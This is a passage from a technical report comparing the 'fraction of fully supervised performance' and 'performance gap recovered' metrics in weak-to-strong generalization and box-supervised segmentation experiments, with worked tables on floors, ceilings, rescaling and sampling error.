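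Finally, the ceiling should reflect the larger model's capability, but it also depends on how researchers train the model. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues got an average accuracy of 82% by fine-tuning the whole model on ground truth, but 72% with a linear probe on its unchanged features. If a supervisor scored 65% and a student 75%, the PGR would be 59% with the fine-tuned ceiling and 143% with the probe. The probe's accuracy rose to 78% when they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training the probe on ground truth.

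The ImageNet ceilings have a similar limitation. With 40,000 photographs and 1,000 classes, a probe trains on about 40 examples of each class. More labelled photographs would probably have raised the ceilings, even with the same network features.

A new training method can raise the ceiling as well as the student's score. For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues tried an extra round of training on the text of the chatbot conversations, without showing the model which replies people had preferred. The student improved, but so did the model trained on ground truth. They therefore gave the ceiling model the same extra training before recalculating PGR, which still rose by roughly 10 to 20 points. With the old ceiling, the rise would have been larger because it would have included improvement that the ground-truth model shared.

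## What happens when the same experiment is scored both ways?

The formulas for *R* and PGR differ only in the floor, so anyone who knows the floor as a share of the ceiling can convert one metric into the other.

### The formula that links the metrics

Let *W* be the floor divided by the ceiling, *w* / *c*. In the earlier example, with a floor of 60, a student at 70 and a ceiling of 80, *W* is 75%. Dividing the top and bottom of the PGR formula by *c* gives

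PGR = (s/c − w/c) / (c/c − w/c) = (R − W) / (1 − W)

Solving for *R* gives

R = W + (1 − W) × PGR

So *R* is the supervisor's share of the ceiling plus the part of the remaining gap that the student closed. In the example, that is 75% + 25% × 50%, or 87.5%.

*R* is PGR with the floor, *W*, set at zero. With any higher floor, PGR is lower than *R* unless the student reaches the ceiling. The table shows how much lower it is for a student with an *R* of 95%.

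| Floor as a share of the ceiling, *W* | R | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 95% |
| 80% | 95% | 75% |
| 90% | 95% | 50% |
| 97% | 95% | −67% |

In the last row, the student reaches 95% of the fully supervised score but still performs worse than its supervisor. Raising *R* by one point raises PGR by 1 / (1 − *W*) points, which is 5 points when *W* is 80% and about 33 points when *W* is 97%.

In weak-to-strong experiments, *W* is often high. It was between 69% and 75% when GPT-2 supervised Qwen-14B on three question datasets, and 93% on the medical exam questions used by Jeon and colleagues. A student can therefore have a high *R* without improving on its supervisor. In *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on the labels of a weaker vision model. Two common ways of adapting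 CLIP often left it performing close to the weaker model. Such a student has a PGR near zero but an *R* close to *W*.

Converting a published PGR to *R* also requires *W*. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days improving weak-to-strong training methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. AI agents running on Claude then worked for five more days and reached 0.97. If the supervisor scored half as much as the ceiling model, *R* rose from 62% to 99%. If it scored 90% as much, *R* rose only from 92% to 99.7%, although the agents had closed nearly all of the gap that the human researchers left.

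### The box experiment with a floor

Khoreva and colleagues report a score that can serve as a floor for their experiment. They used the true boxes in the validation images as masks, without a trained network, and got 62.2 mIoU, which is 90% of the 69.1 that the network reached when trained on real masks. This floor is not exactly a weak supervisor's score, because it starts from boxes that a person drew, while a trained network has to find the objects in a new image.

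The mIoU scores below come from their paper. The PGR values were calculated for this report, with 62.2 as the floor. Both percentages use 69.1 as the ceiling.

| Labels used to train the network | mIoU | R | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled boxes, ten rounds of training | 61.2 | 89% | −14% |
| MCG segments | 62.6 | 91% | 6% |
| Inner 20% of each box, ten rounds of training | 62.7 | 91% | 7% |
| GrabCut+ segments | 63.4 | 92% | 17% |
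| GrabCut+ segments, uncertain pixels ignored | 64.3 | 93% | 30% |
| Pixels where MCG and GrabCut+ agree | 65.7 | 95% | 51% |

For the fifth row, Khoreva and colleagues ran GrabCut+ about 150 times per box with slightly different settings. They labelled a pixel as part of the object if at least 70% of the runs included it, as background if fewer than 20% did, and as "ignore" otherwise.

The six methods are within 7 points of each other on *R* but 65 points apart on PGR. *R* suggests that even plain filled boxes work well, but PGR shows that a network trained on them makes slightly worse masks than the boxes themselves. The best method adds about half of what real masks would add. Someone buying labels can still rely on its 95%, because the best network is only 3.4 points below full supervision. But drawing rectangles already achieves most of that 95%, so it is a poor measure of how much the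 training method contributed.

### The ImageNet students as a fraction of full supervision

For the ImageNet experiment, Burns and colleagues report PGR, so here *R* is the new arithmetic. AlexNet, the supervisor, has an accuracy of 56.6%.

| Student | Student accuracy | Ceiling | *W* | R | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 89% | 95% | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 76% | 86% | 42% |

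A ResNet-50 student that only matched AlexNet's accuracy would have an *R* of 89%, higher than the 86% of the actual ViT-B/8 student, which beat AlexNet by 7.6 points. Reporting *W* alongside *R* would let readers tell the two cases apart.

The ResNet-50 student also has almost the same numbers as the best box-trained segmentation network. Both have an *R* of 95%. The student has a floor at 89% of its ceiling and a PGR of 58%, compared with 90% and 51% for the segmentation network. A reader who saw only the usual metric from each field would compare 95% for the box experiment with 58% for the ResNet-50 student and conclude that the box experiment had gone much better. Percentages from different tasks can't show which student is better, but the difference between 95% and 58% comes almost entirely from the choice of metric.

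### When the metrics agree on a ranking

If two students have the same floor *w* and the same ceiling *c*, and *c* is greater than *w*, then *R* and PGR both rank them in the same order as their raw scores. Suppose that *s₁* > *s₂*. Dividing both scores by *c*, a positive number, keeps the order, so the first student has the higher *R*. Subtracting *w* from both scores and dividing by *c* − *w* also keeps the order, so the first student has the higher PGR.

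Song and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 segmentation network on Pascal boxes and reached 70.2 mIoU, compared with 69.4 for Khoreva and colleagues. Both papers give 74.5 as the fully supervised score. Song and colleagues therefore lead by 94% to 93% on *R* and, with the boxes as the floor, by 65% to 59% on PGR.

The proof fails if the supervisor beats the ceiling model, because dividing by a negative number reverses the order. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in that case. For one pair of models, its results table has a dash in place of PGR on two of the four datasets.

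### When the metrics disagree

*R* and PGR can move in opposite directions if the ceiling changes. Khoreva and colleagues repeated their box experiment with a larger network and with extra training images from COCO. Used directly as masks, the boxes score 62.2 in every case, because that score doesn't depend on a network or its training images.

| Network | Training images | Trained on boxes | Trained on masks | R | PGR |
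|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Pascal | 65.7 | 69.1 | 95.1% | 51% |
| ResNet-101 | Pascal | 69.4 | 74.5 | 93.2% | 59% |
| VGG16 | Pascal and COCO | 68.9 | 72.3 | 95.3% | 66% |
| ResNet-101 | Pascal and COCO | 74.2 | 77.7 | 95.5% | 77% |

Moving from VGG16 to ResNet-101 on the Pascal images lowers *R* by about 2 points and raises PGR by about 8. The larger network raises the ceiling by 5.4 points and the box-trained score by 3.7, or 69% as much. *R* falls because 69% is below the 95% of the ceiling that the box-trained model reached with VGG16, and PGR rises because 69% is above the 51% of the gap that it had covered.

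The same reasoning applies to any change that raises the ceiling while the floor stays fixed. If the ratio of the student's gain to the ceiling's gain is between the old PGR and the old *R*, the two metrics move in opposite directions. If the ratio is below both, both metrics fall.

Both metrics fell on ImageNet when ViT-B/8 replaced ResNet-50 as the student. Fully supervised accuracy rose by 11.2 points, but the student's accuracy rose by only 3.5, or 31% of that. Someone who needs a classifier and has only AlexNet's labels should still choose the ViT-B/8 student, because it is more accurate.

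In the repeat by Jeon and colleagues, the ViT-B/8 student had a lower *R* than the original ResNet-50 student (90% against 95%) but a higher PGR (61% against 58%). Different teams trained the two students, so this is weak evidence about which network learns better from AlexNet, but a reader could support either answer by choosing the metric.

The two metrics can also move in opposite directions when the supervisor changes. Suppose the ceiling is 80, a supervisor scoring 60 produces a student scoring 72, and a better supervisor scoring 70 produces a student scoring 74. *R* rises from 90% to 92.5%, but PGR falls from 60% to 40%, because the supervisor's score rose by 10 points and the student's by only 2. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) uses test accuracy in its main text and gives PGR only in an appendix, on the grounds that differences in PGR between weak models do not offer "meaningful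 insights". One reason may be that each weak model's own score sets the floor for its PGR, so the floor differs between models.

Averages over several datasets can disagree even when every method faces the same floors and ceilings. In this invented example, two methods are tested on two datasets:

| | Floor | Ceiling | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on dataset 1 | 60 | 80 | 76 | 70 |
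| Score on dataset 2 | 78 | 80 | 78.4 | 79.6 |
| Average R | | | 96.5% | 93.5% |
| Average PGR | | | 50% | 65% |

Method A is 6 points better on the first dataset and 1.2 points worse on the second. The gap on the second dataset is only 2 points wide, so 1.2 points there equal 60 points of PGR, twice as much as the 6 points on the first. The ceilings are equal, so a point of score counts the same towards average *R* on both datasets, and method A has the higher average.

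### Accuracy, error rate and log-odds

PGR stays the same under any linear rescaling of the scores. If every score *x* becomes *ax* + *b*, then *b* cancels when we subtract the floor and *a* cancels when we divide:

((as + b) − (aw + b)) / ((ac + b) − (aw + b)) = a(s − w) / a(c − w) = PGR

Switching from accuracy to error rate is a rescaling of this kind, with *a* = −1 and *b* = 100%. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) defines PGR as the fall in error from supervisor to student divided by the fall in error from supervisor to ceiling model. When error is measured as error rate, this gives the same percentage as the accuracy formula.

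*R* does change when it is calculated from error rates instead of accuracy. The ViT-B/8 student has 86% of its ceiling model's accuracy, but it misclassifies 35.8% of the photographs compared with the ceiling model's 25.1%, so it makes 43% more errors. The ResNet-50 student makes 8% more errors than its ceiling model. If mistakes cost money, the error comparison is more useful, and it can look much worse than *R* when accuracy is high. For example, a student with 97% accuracy has 98% of the score of a ceiling model with 99% accuracy, but makes three times as many mistakes.

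Other ratios of errors have the same weakness. *Discrepancies are Virtue* also divides the error of a large model trained directly on a limited set of correct labels by the error of the weak-to-strong student. It measures error as excess risk, which leaves out error that even the best possible predictor would make. If the two models have excess errors of 4% and 2%, the ratio is 2. Adding 10% of unavoidable error to both would reduce the ratio to 14 / 12, about 1.2. PGR would stay the same, because the extra 10% cancels.

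A nonlinear rescaling changes PGR. Statisticians often convert a proportion *p* into log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Suppose the supervisor is right on 90% of questions, the student on 97% and the ceiling model on 99%.

| Scale | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | R | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 97% | 99% | 98% | 78% |
| Errors per 100 questions | 10 | 3 | 1 | 300% | 78% |
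| Log-odds | 2.20 | 3.48 | 4.60 | 76% | 53% |

Errors fall from 10 for the supervisor to 3 for the student and 1 for the ceiling. Each step divides the errors by roughly three, so on the log-odds scale the student is about halfway from the supervisor to the ceiling. On the accuracy scale it is more than three quarters of the way, because the first step corrects seven answers and the second only two. Accuracy is the natural scale if each additional right answer is worth the same. Log-odds makes more sense if halving a low error rate counts as much as halving a higher one.

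Converting accuracy to log-odds changes PGR less in the middle of the scale. The two ImageNet students have PGRs of 57% and 38% in log-odds, compared with 58% and 42% in accuracy. Their *R* values drop much further, from 95% and 86% in accuracy to 77% and 53% in log-odds. Log-odds are zero at 50% accuracy, so the conversion also moves the zero point of *R* to 50% accuracy, which has no special meaning in a task with 1,000 classes.

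### IoU and Dice

Segmentation researchers face a similar choice between IoU and Dice, another measure of overlap:

Dice = 2 × correct / (true + predicted)

*From Formulas to Protocols* (2026) gives the conversion between them:

Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)

Suppose that a box-trained network segments one region with an IoU of 0.657 and a mask-trained network segments it with an IoU of 0.691, so *R* is 95%. The same two masks have Dice scores of 0.793 and 0.817, which give an *R* of 97%. The apparent loss from training on boxes falls from 5% to 3%, although the predictions have not changed.

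Converting the scores from IoU to Dice multiplies PGR and the fraction of fully supervised performance by the same factor. Substituting the conversion into either formula and simplifying gives a factor of (1 + *c*) / (1 + *s*), where *c* is the fully supervised model's IoU and *s* is the IoU of the model being evaluated, both written as fractions. Here the factor is 1.691 / 1.657, or 1.02. With a floor of 0.622 IoU, PGR rises from 51% to 52%.

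The factor is larger when the student is further from the ceiling. For poles in the Cityscapes street scenes, *R* is 59% in IoU and would be 69% in Dice.

According to *Metrics reloaded* (2022), computer vision researchers usually prefer IoU and medical imaging researchers prefer Dice. A medical paper could therefore report a higher *R* than a computer vision paper for equally good masks.

*Metrics reloaded* also notes that IoU and Dice rank methods the same way in most applications. They always do for a single region, since a higher IoU means a higher Dice. But *From Formulas to Protocols* warns that the rankings can differ once researchers average each measure over images. Suppose one network scores 0.50 IoU on each of two images, while another scores 0.05 and 0.97. The second network has the higher average IoU (0.51 against 0.50) but the lower average Dice (0.54 against 0.67). With a shared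 floor and ceiling, the second network would have the higher *R* and PGR if the researchers averaged IoU, and the first would if they averaged Dice.

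## How does the choice of floor change the result?

The box experiment has no weaker model whose score could set the floor. The best box-trained network has a PGR of 51% only if the floor is the score of the human-drawn boxes, and other floors would also be reasonable.

### Candidate floors in the box experiment

Khoreva and colleagues report other scores that could serve as the floor besides the 62.2 mIoU for the human-drawn boxes. Filling in the boxes that Fast R-CNN, an object detector, draws on the same images gives 44.3. They also list earlier methods that trained a segmentation network on filled boxes, the better of which reached 52.5. The student's score of 65.7 and the ceiling of 69.1 are the same in every row below.

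| What sets the floor | Floor (mIoU) | PGR of the best student |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes drawn by a detector | 44.3 | 86% |
| Earlier network trained on filled boxes | 52.5 | 80% |
| Boxes drawn by people | 62.2 | 51% |

Each floor compares the student with a different alternative. The 86% measures progress over what someone with only box labels could get by training a detector and filling in its boxes. The 80% measures progress over a network trained on the crudest labels, but it also reflects differences in training between the papers.

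The human-drawn boxes are an awkward floor because a person has already found, labelled and boxed every object in the validation images, while the student gets only the images. If the student misses a sheep, it loses all of that sheep's pixels, but the human-drawn boxes include every sheep. The 17.9-point gap between the two box floors is roughly how much the score drops when the objects have to be found and named automatically.

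The network trained for ten rounds on filled boxes was the weakest method in the earlier comparison. Its PGR is −14% with the human-drawn boxes as the floor, but 68% with the detector's boxes. The negative figure therefore doesn't show that the network learned less than its labels contained.

The detector is also an imperfect floor because it is a separate network with its own mistakes. Replacing it with a better detector would lower the student's PGR even if the student stayed the same.

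Using the score of pseudo-masks, the approximate masks made from the boxes, as the floor would mix the quality of the masks with the difficulty of the images. Researchers make pseudo-masks for the training images but score the student on validation images, so the two scores being subtracted come from different images. *MixSIS*, for example, compared masks on COCO training images. Pseudo-masks otherwise seem the closest match to a weak supervisor's labels, because the student trains on them.

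The floor and the student need to be scored the same way, even when both are tested on validation images. Khoreva and colleagues reported a mean IoU of 75.2 for GrabCut+ on Pascal validation images, but they scored it on about 3,400 windows around single objects, with the box given. The student had to label whole images with 21 classes. Using 75.2 as the floor would put it above the ceiling of 69.1 and give the student a meaningless PGR of 156%.

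### A pseudo-mask floor that takes the same test

Khoreva and colleagues' instance segmentation experiment avoids these problems. Their network, trained on GrabCut+ masks, receives a photograph and a detected box and outlines the object inside the box. On the validation images, they also ran GrabCut+ on the detector's boxes, along with the original GrabCut and two simpler rules that fill the box or draw an ellipse inside it. GrabCut+ is therefore a counterpart to the weak supervisor, since it produced the network's training labels and was evaluated on the same task.

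The student's average precision was 44.8 when a predicted mask needed an IoU of at least 0.5 to count as correct, and 16.3 when it needed at least 0.75. The same network trained on real masks reached 47.5 and 20.2.

| Floor | AP at 0.5 | PGR at 0.5 | AP at 0.75 | PGR at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filled box | 21.6 | 90% | 1.8 | 79% |
| Ellipse in the box | 29.5 | 85% | 3.9 | 76% |
| GrabCut | 38.5 | 70% | 13.9 | 38% |
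| GrabCut+ | 41.1 | 58% | 17.8 | −63% |

The student closes more than half of the gap between GrabCut+ and full supervision at the looser threshold, but at the stricter one it does worse than GrabCut+, which made its labels. Someone who needs accurate outlines would therefore do better to run GrabCut+ on the detected boxes than to use the student. They couldn't tell this from *R*, which is 81% at the stricter threshold, or from PGR with filled boxes as the floor, which is 79%.

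### Supervisors with equal accuracy and different errors

In weak-to-strong research, the supervisor's accuracy is an obvious floor, but two supervisors with the same accuracy can be very different to learn from.

Suppose a supervisor labels yes-or-no questions and gets 70% of them right, which sets the floor at 70%. If its mistakes are random, about 70% of the labels in any group of similar questions are right. A student that sees enough examples fits these labels best by giving the right answer every time, so its PGR can approach 100%. If the supervisor instead gets the longest 30% of questions wrong, the student can learn from the labels to reverse its answer when a question is long. A student that does this scores 70% and has a PGR of zero.

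Burns and colleagues tested this idea with linear probes on science questions. Each supervisor could use only some of the features from a single language model, while the student could use them all. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor's answers, including the mistakes. It hardly improved on its supervisors, and it agreed with them much more often than they were right. Burns and colleagues then made new labels by randomly flipping correct answers until the labels were only as accurate as the earlier supervisors. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels.

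They also combined the two kinds of error by adding random mistakes to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the random mistakes were added. It had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. Its PGR is positive if the floor is the accuracy of the noisy labels, and about zero if the floor is the supervisor's original accuracy.

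In a further experiment on several of the language datasets, Burns and colleagues kept the share of wrong labels equal to a small model's error rate but changed which labels were wrong. Depending on the version, they flipped the labels of random questions, the longest questions, the shortest questions, those on which the ceiling model was least confident, or those it got right with the most confidence. PGR varied widely between versions. Students quickly learned the errors on long questions, but when the errors were random, their accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

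Human reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be random, and a model trained on human writing may be good at predicting them. In the main language experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. But Burns and colleagues warn that these students had never trained on predicting small models' answers, whereas future models will have trained extensively on predicting people. A PGR measured with a small model as supervisor may therefore overestimate the PGR for a human supervisor of the same accuracy.

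### A wider gap between supervisor and ceiling

The size of the gap between floor and ceiling also affects what fraction of it a student can recover. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) varied the floor while keeping the student's design and its 74% ceiling fixed. They used AlexNet as the supervisor on ImageNet photographs and retrained its last layer for different lengths of time to make weaker and stronger versions. PGR was high when the supervisor was close to the ceiling and fell steadily as the gap widened.

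This is not an automatic result of dividing by a larger number. PGR can also be written as

PGR = 1 − (c − s) / (c − w)

so it falls only if the student's shortfall from the ceiling grows proportionally faster than the gap. For example, suppose a supervisor at 64% produces a student at 71%. The gap is 10 points, the shortfall is 3 and PGR is 70%. If a supervisor at 54% produces a student at 62%, the gap has doubled to 20 points but the shortfall has quadrupled to 12, and PGR is 40%. The student has gained 8 points over its supervisor instead of 7, but it is much further from its potential.

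PGR does not always fall as the gap widens. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that PGR rose with the size of the student for a given supervisor, although a larger student usually has a higher ceiling and so a wider gap. On chess, PGR fell as the student grew. A PGR measured with a narrow gap is therefore an uncertain guide to PGR with a wider one, and the gap that matters for human supervision may be very wide.

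Liu and Alahi try to improve the student by using several specialized supervisors. With eight of them, each covers 125 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the training procedure estimates which one should label each photograph. PGR improved by more than 15% over a single supervisor. But with eight supervisors, the choice of floor is less obvious. If every photograph went to the right specialist, each doubling of the number of supervisors would add more than 5 points of accuracy, so eight would add over 15 points. Using that combined accuracy as the floor would give the same student a lower PGR than using the accuracy of a single general supervisor.

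### Students that do worse than their supervisor

A supervisor can also become weaker because the images are unfamiliar. Jeon and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with artificial damage such as blur, fog or noise. AlexNet, which had learned from clean photographs, labelled the damaged ones. A DINO ResNet-50 student was then trained on those labels and tested on damaged photographs. The student did worse than AlexNet on 11 of the 19 kinds of damage.

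The count of 11 comes from averaging two versions of the experiment. With the standard AlexNet, the student's PGR was negative on 6 kinds of damage. After Jeon and colleagues had retrained AlexNet's last layer, it was negative on 14. On four of the 11, the average is within one percentage point of zero. Selected results with the standard AlexNet show how small the losses were:

| Damage | Floor | Ceiling | Gap | PGR |
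|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 64.0% | 7.7 | 74.0% |
| Saturated colours | 45.7% | 59.7% | 14.0 | 44.4% |
| Reduced or increased contrast | 9.2% | 52.0% | 42.9 | 2.7% |
| Impulse noise | 4.2% | 37.1% | 32.9 | −1.8% |
| Glass blur | 10.7% | 30.9% | 20.2 | −9.0% |

On impulse noise, a PGR of −1.8% means the student scored about 0.6 points below its supervisor in accuracy. Even on glass blur, the worst case, the difference was less than 2 points. The students mostly stayed close to a supervisor that was nearly always wrong, while the same network trained on correct labels did far better. Gap width doesn't fully explain the failures. The gap was widest for contrast, where PGR was slightly positive, and only half as wide for glass blur.

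Jeon and colleagues' method, RAVEN, trains the student on a weighted mixture of several supervisors' labels and adjusts the weights during training. In the version with the retrained AlexNet, RAVEN cut the number of negative results from 14 to 2. Across three other image datasets with unfamiliar data, they report that it improved PGR by 55% and accuracy by 3.7% compared with the best competing way of combining supervisors. The PGR figure is much larger because PGR started low, rising from 10.4% to 16.1%. For a single dataset, the ratio between two methods' PGRs is (*s₂* − *w*) / (*s₁* − *w*), where *w* is the floor and *s₁* and *s₂* are the two students' scores. The ceiling cancels, and the ratio can be very large if the first student has barely passed the floor.

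A positive PGR doesn't prove that the weak labels helped, because the formula doesn't include the larger model's score before fine-tuning. If that score is 68% and the supervisor's is 60%, a student that ends at 66% scores above the floor even though the weak labels made it worse.

PGR also has no lower limit, so a very negative value doesn't necessarily mean the student did very badly. Jeon and colleagues tested an earlier method, which combines three supervisors by Bayesian estimation, on judging the sentiment of Amazon reviews. In one case the student scored 3.5 points below its supervisor and had a PGR of −218%, because the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling was only 1.6 points. In another, the student fell 7.3 points below its supervisor, about twice as far, but its PGR was −78% because the gap was 9.3 points.

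### Sampling error

A narrow gap also magnifies chance errors in the scores. PGR depends on three scores, and each would be slightly different on another set of test examples. The derivative of PGR with respect to each score gives the effect of a small error in it:

- For the student score *s*, it is 1 / (*c* − *w*).
- For the ceiling *c*, it is −PGR / (*c* − *w*).
- For the floor *w*, it is −(1 − PGR) / (*c* − *w*).

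For a given PGR, halving the gap doubles the effect of every error. The last derivative also shows how sensitive a result is to the choice of floor. Burns and colleagues' ResNet-50 student on ImageNet had a PGR of 58% and a gap of 7.1 points, so raising its floor by one point would lower PGR by about 6 points. The effect would be smaller if the student were closer to its ceiling.

If the errors in the three scores are independent, their squared effects add up, and the standard error (SE) of PGR is approximately

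SE(PGR) ≈ √(SE(s)² + PGR² × SE(c)² + (1 − PGR)² × SE(w)²) / (c − w)

The ResNet-50 student was tested on 10,000 photographs, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.5 points. Combining these errors gives 0.60 points, and dividing by the 7.1-point gap gives PGR a standard error of about 8.4 percentage points. A 95% interval around the published 57.8% would run from about 41% to 74%. The standard error of *R*, here 95%, is only 1.1 percentage points because *R* divides by the whole ceiling of 63.7 instead of the gap.

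All three models classified the same photographs, so their errors are not independent. If the test happens to contain many easy photographs, all three scores rise together. The three derivatives sum to zero, so an equal rise in all the scores leaves PGR unchanged. A photograph that all three models get right, or all three get wrong, therefore adds nothing to the standard error. If each pair of models had a correlation of 0.5 between their right and wrong answers, the standard error would fall from 8.4 to about 6 points.

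Jeon and colleagues' result on undamaged photographs is a rough check because it uses the same pair of models. Over five random splits of the images, PGR averaged 74.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. That spread is close to what a correlation of 0.5 would produce, although the splits also changed the training photographs. The average is 16 points above the figure Burns and colleagues published, about as large a difference as would normally arise by chance. Differences in training may explain some of it.

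Paired resampling is a better way to estimate the error because it doesn't require guessing the correlations. Researchers draw 10,000 photographs at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and keep the three models' answers to each photograph together. They calculate *w*, *s*, *c* and PGR on this sample and repeat the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting PGR values is the interval. Resampling each model's answers separately would lose the correlations and usually make the interval too wide.

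Resampling also works better than the formula when the gap is small. The formula approximates PGR as linear near the measured scores, which is inaccurate if the gap could plausibly be zero. In that case, some resampled ceilings will be below the floor, a sign that researchers cannot get a meaningful PGR from the data.

A larger test set reduces the standard error, but the number of examples needed to keep it constant grows with the inverse square of the gap. If the gap were 2 points instead of 7.1, researchers would need about 125,000 photographs. The interval would still leave out variation between training runs and any error in the ceiling from how researchers trained it.

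### Averaging over several tasks

Narrow gaps cause a similar problem when researchers average PGR over several tasks. In this invented example, the student scores 10 points above its supervisor on one task and 2 points below it on the other.

| | Floor | Student | Ceiling | R | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 87.5% | 50% |
| Task 2 | 88 | 86 | 89 | 96.6% | −200% |
| Mean of the two percentages | | | | 92.1% | −75% |
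| Calculated from average scores | 74 | 78 | 84.5 | 92.3% | 38% |

The student beat its supervisor by 4 points on average, but the mean PGR is −75%, which would suggest that training on weak labels did serious harm. Calculating PGR from the average scores instead gives 38%. For *R*, averaging the individual values and calculating from the average scores give nearly the same result, because the ceilings are similar and neither is close to zero.

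Calculating PGR from average scores weights each task's PGR by its gap. Task 1 has a gap of 20 points and task 2 a gap of 1, so task 1 gets 20 times the weight. This keeps a one-point gap from dominating the result, but a few tasks with wide gaps can determine it instead. A researcher who wants to know how often weak supervision works would want task 2 to count for more.

The median that Burns and colleagues report gives every dataset equal weight. A PGR of −200% on one dataset has the same effect as a PGR of −5%.

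A median can hide many failures. If PGR were 80% on 12 datasets and −50% on the other 10, the median would be 80%, the same as if it were 80% on all 22. Readers also can't calculate the median PGR from the median accuracies, because the middle dataset may differ for each score. Burns and colleagues do plot the accuracies for every dataset, identified by number instead of name, so readers can look for these failures.

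## When is the fully supervised model not an upper limit?

Both metrics use the score of one fully supervised model as the ceiling. That score depends on the model's network, training images and learning rate, and on the labels people made for it. Another model could score higher on the same task, and sometimes the student trained with weaker supervision does.

### What a low ceiling does to the metrics

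Suppose a team reports a ceiling of *c′*, but the same network would score *c* with better training, where *c* is higher. The student and the floor stay the same. Because *s* is positive, dividing it by the smaller number gives a larger result:

s / c′ > s / c

So a low ceiling always inflates *R*. It also inflates PGR if the student beats its supervisor and the low ceiling is still above the floor:

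(s − w) / (c′ − w) > (s − w) / (c − w)

A low ceiling raises PGR when the student outperforms its supervisor, because the numerator is positive and the denominator shrinks but stays above zero. If the student performs worse than its supervisor, the numerator is negative and a low ceiling makes PGR more negative.

If the ceiling model scores *c′* but could have scored *c* with better training, *R* is too high by a factor of *c* / *c′* and PGR by a factor of (*c* − *w*) / (*c′* − *w*), where *w* is the floor. The PGR factor is larger for any floor above zero, because subtracting the floor from both ceilings increases their ratio. The earlier student had a floor of 60, a score of 70 and a ceiling of 80. If better training could have brought the ceiling model to 90, *R* should have been 78% instead of 87.5%, and PGR 33% instead of 50%.

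### Whose ceiling?

The table repeats the earlier BoxSup comparison and adds WSSL, another box-trained method that Khoreva and colleagues compare with. The scores are mIoU on the Pascal validation images.

| Method | Student | Own ceiling | R with own ceiling | R with 69.1 as ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoxSup | 62.0 | 63.8 | 97% | 90% |
| WSSL | 60.6 | 67.6 | 90% | 88% |
| Khoreva and colleagues | 65.7 | 69.1 | 95% | 95% |

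If we divide each method's score by the fully supervised score in its own paper, BoxSup ranks above a method that outscores it by 3.7 points. The choice of ceiling affects performance gap recovered (PGR) more than it affects the fraction of fully supervised performance. BoxSup scored 52.3 when trained on plain rectangles. With that score as the floor, its PGR is 84% using its own paper's ceiling and 58% using the other paper's higher ceiling.

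All three teams used versions of the DeepLab network. BoxSup used a version that takes in a smaller area of the image for each prediction and trained it for 45 passes through the images, while Khoreva and colleagues trained theirs for about 18. Longer training therefore doesn't explain Khoreva and colleagues' higher ceiling, but too many other settings differ to say what does. To check that their fully supervised model had trained for long enough, Khoreva and colleagues gave it the equivalent of three rounds of training, and the extra rounds helped only marginally.

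In one experiment, BoxSup scored 68.2 with masks for Pascal and boxes for COCO, slightly more than the 68.1 its fully supervised model scored with masks for both. A difference of 0.1 points doesn't show that boxes are better than masks. Khoreva and colleagues got 72.3 with masks for both datasets, and if that is the upper limit, BoxSup's *R* is 94%.

*R* can become meaningless when the fully supervised score comes from an unrelated network. *LASA* (2026) segments hand-drawn scenes with a weakly supervised network based on CLIP, and lists SketchSeger, a fully supervised network, as a reference. On one set of sketches, the weakly supervised network scores 60.95 mIoU and SketchSeger scores 51.81, so *R* would be 118%. On another, the scores are 73.97 and 17.35, so *R* would be 426%. CLIP scores 21.03 on that second set without training on sketches, so 17.35 can hardly be the most that full supervision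 could achieve. *LASA* cautions that differences between the two networks' training and evaluation protocols may account for part of the gap.

### Which images did the ceiling model train on?

Khoreva and colleagues reached 68.9 with Pascal and COCO boxes. They describe this as matching full supervision, since it is 99.7% of the score from Pascal masks alone, but it is 95% of the score from masks on both sets. A buyer of labels can learn from the first figure that many more boxed images can replace the Pascal masks, while the second compares boxes and masks on the same images. Measured against the Pascal-only ceiling, their network trained on Pascal masks and COCO boxes would have an *R* of 104%, simply because it had ten times as many images.

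The choice is harder in *3D Guided Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (Sun, Zhang and Barnes, 2020). The paper uses indoor photographs that come with depth maps and camera positions, with boxes drawn on 1,822 of them. Its method projects the pixels in each box into a three-dimensional model of the room. A box around a chair may also include part of the wall behind it, but a point that falls inside the chair's box from many viewpoints is probably part of the chair. The method then projects the likely points back onto the photographs, including those without boxes, and cleans up the result. This gave approximate masks for 4,028 training images.

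A network trained on those masks scored 72.27 mIoU over four kinds of object and a "clutter" class. Sun and colleagues also trained the same network on real masks, once for each of the two image counts. The performance gap recovered (PGR) figures use the score of a network trained on filled boxes, 61.78, as the floor.

| Ceiling | Ceiling score | R | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks on 1,822 images | 75.30 | 96% | 78% |
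| Masks on 4,028 images | 79.38 | 91% | 60% |

The lower ceiling matches the number of images that people labelled, and the higher one matches the number that the student trained on. Neither quite fits, because the student also had the 3D data. Someone with 1,822 real masks could have used that data to project them onto the other photographs, and would probably have scored between the two ceilings. The dataset's creators made its masks by labelling a 3D model of the building and projecting the labels onto the photographs. For a buyer with the same equipment, 4,028 masks may therefore be a realistic alternative, which would make 91% the better figure.

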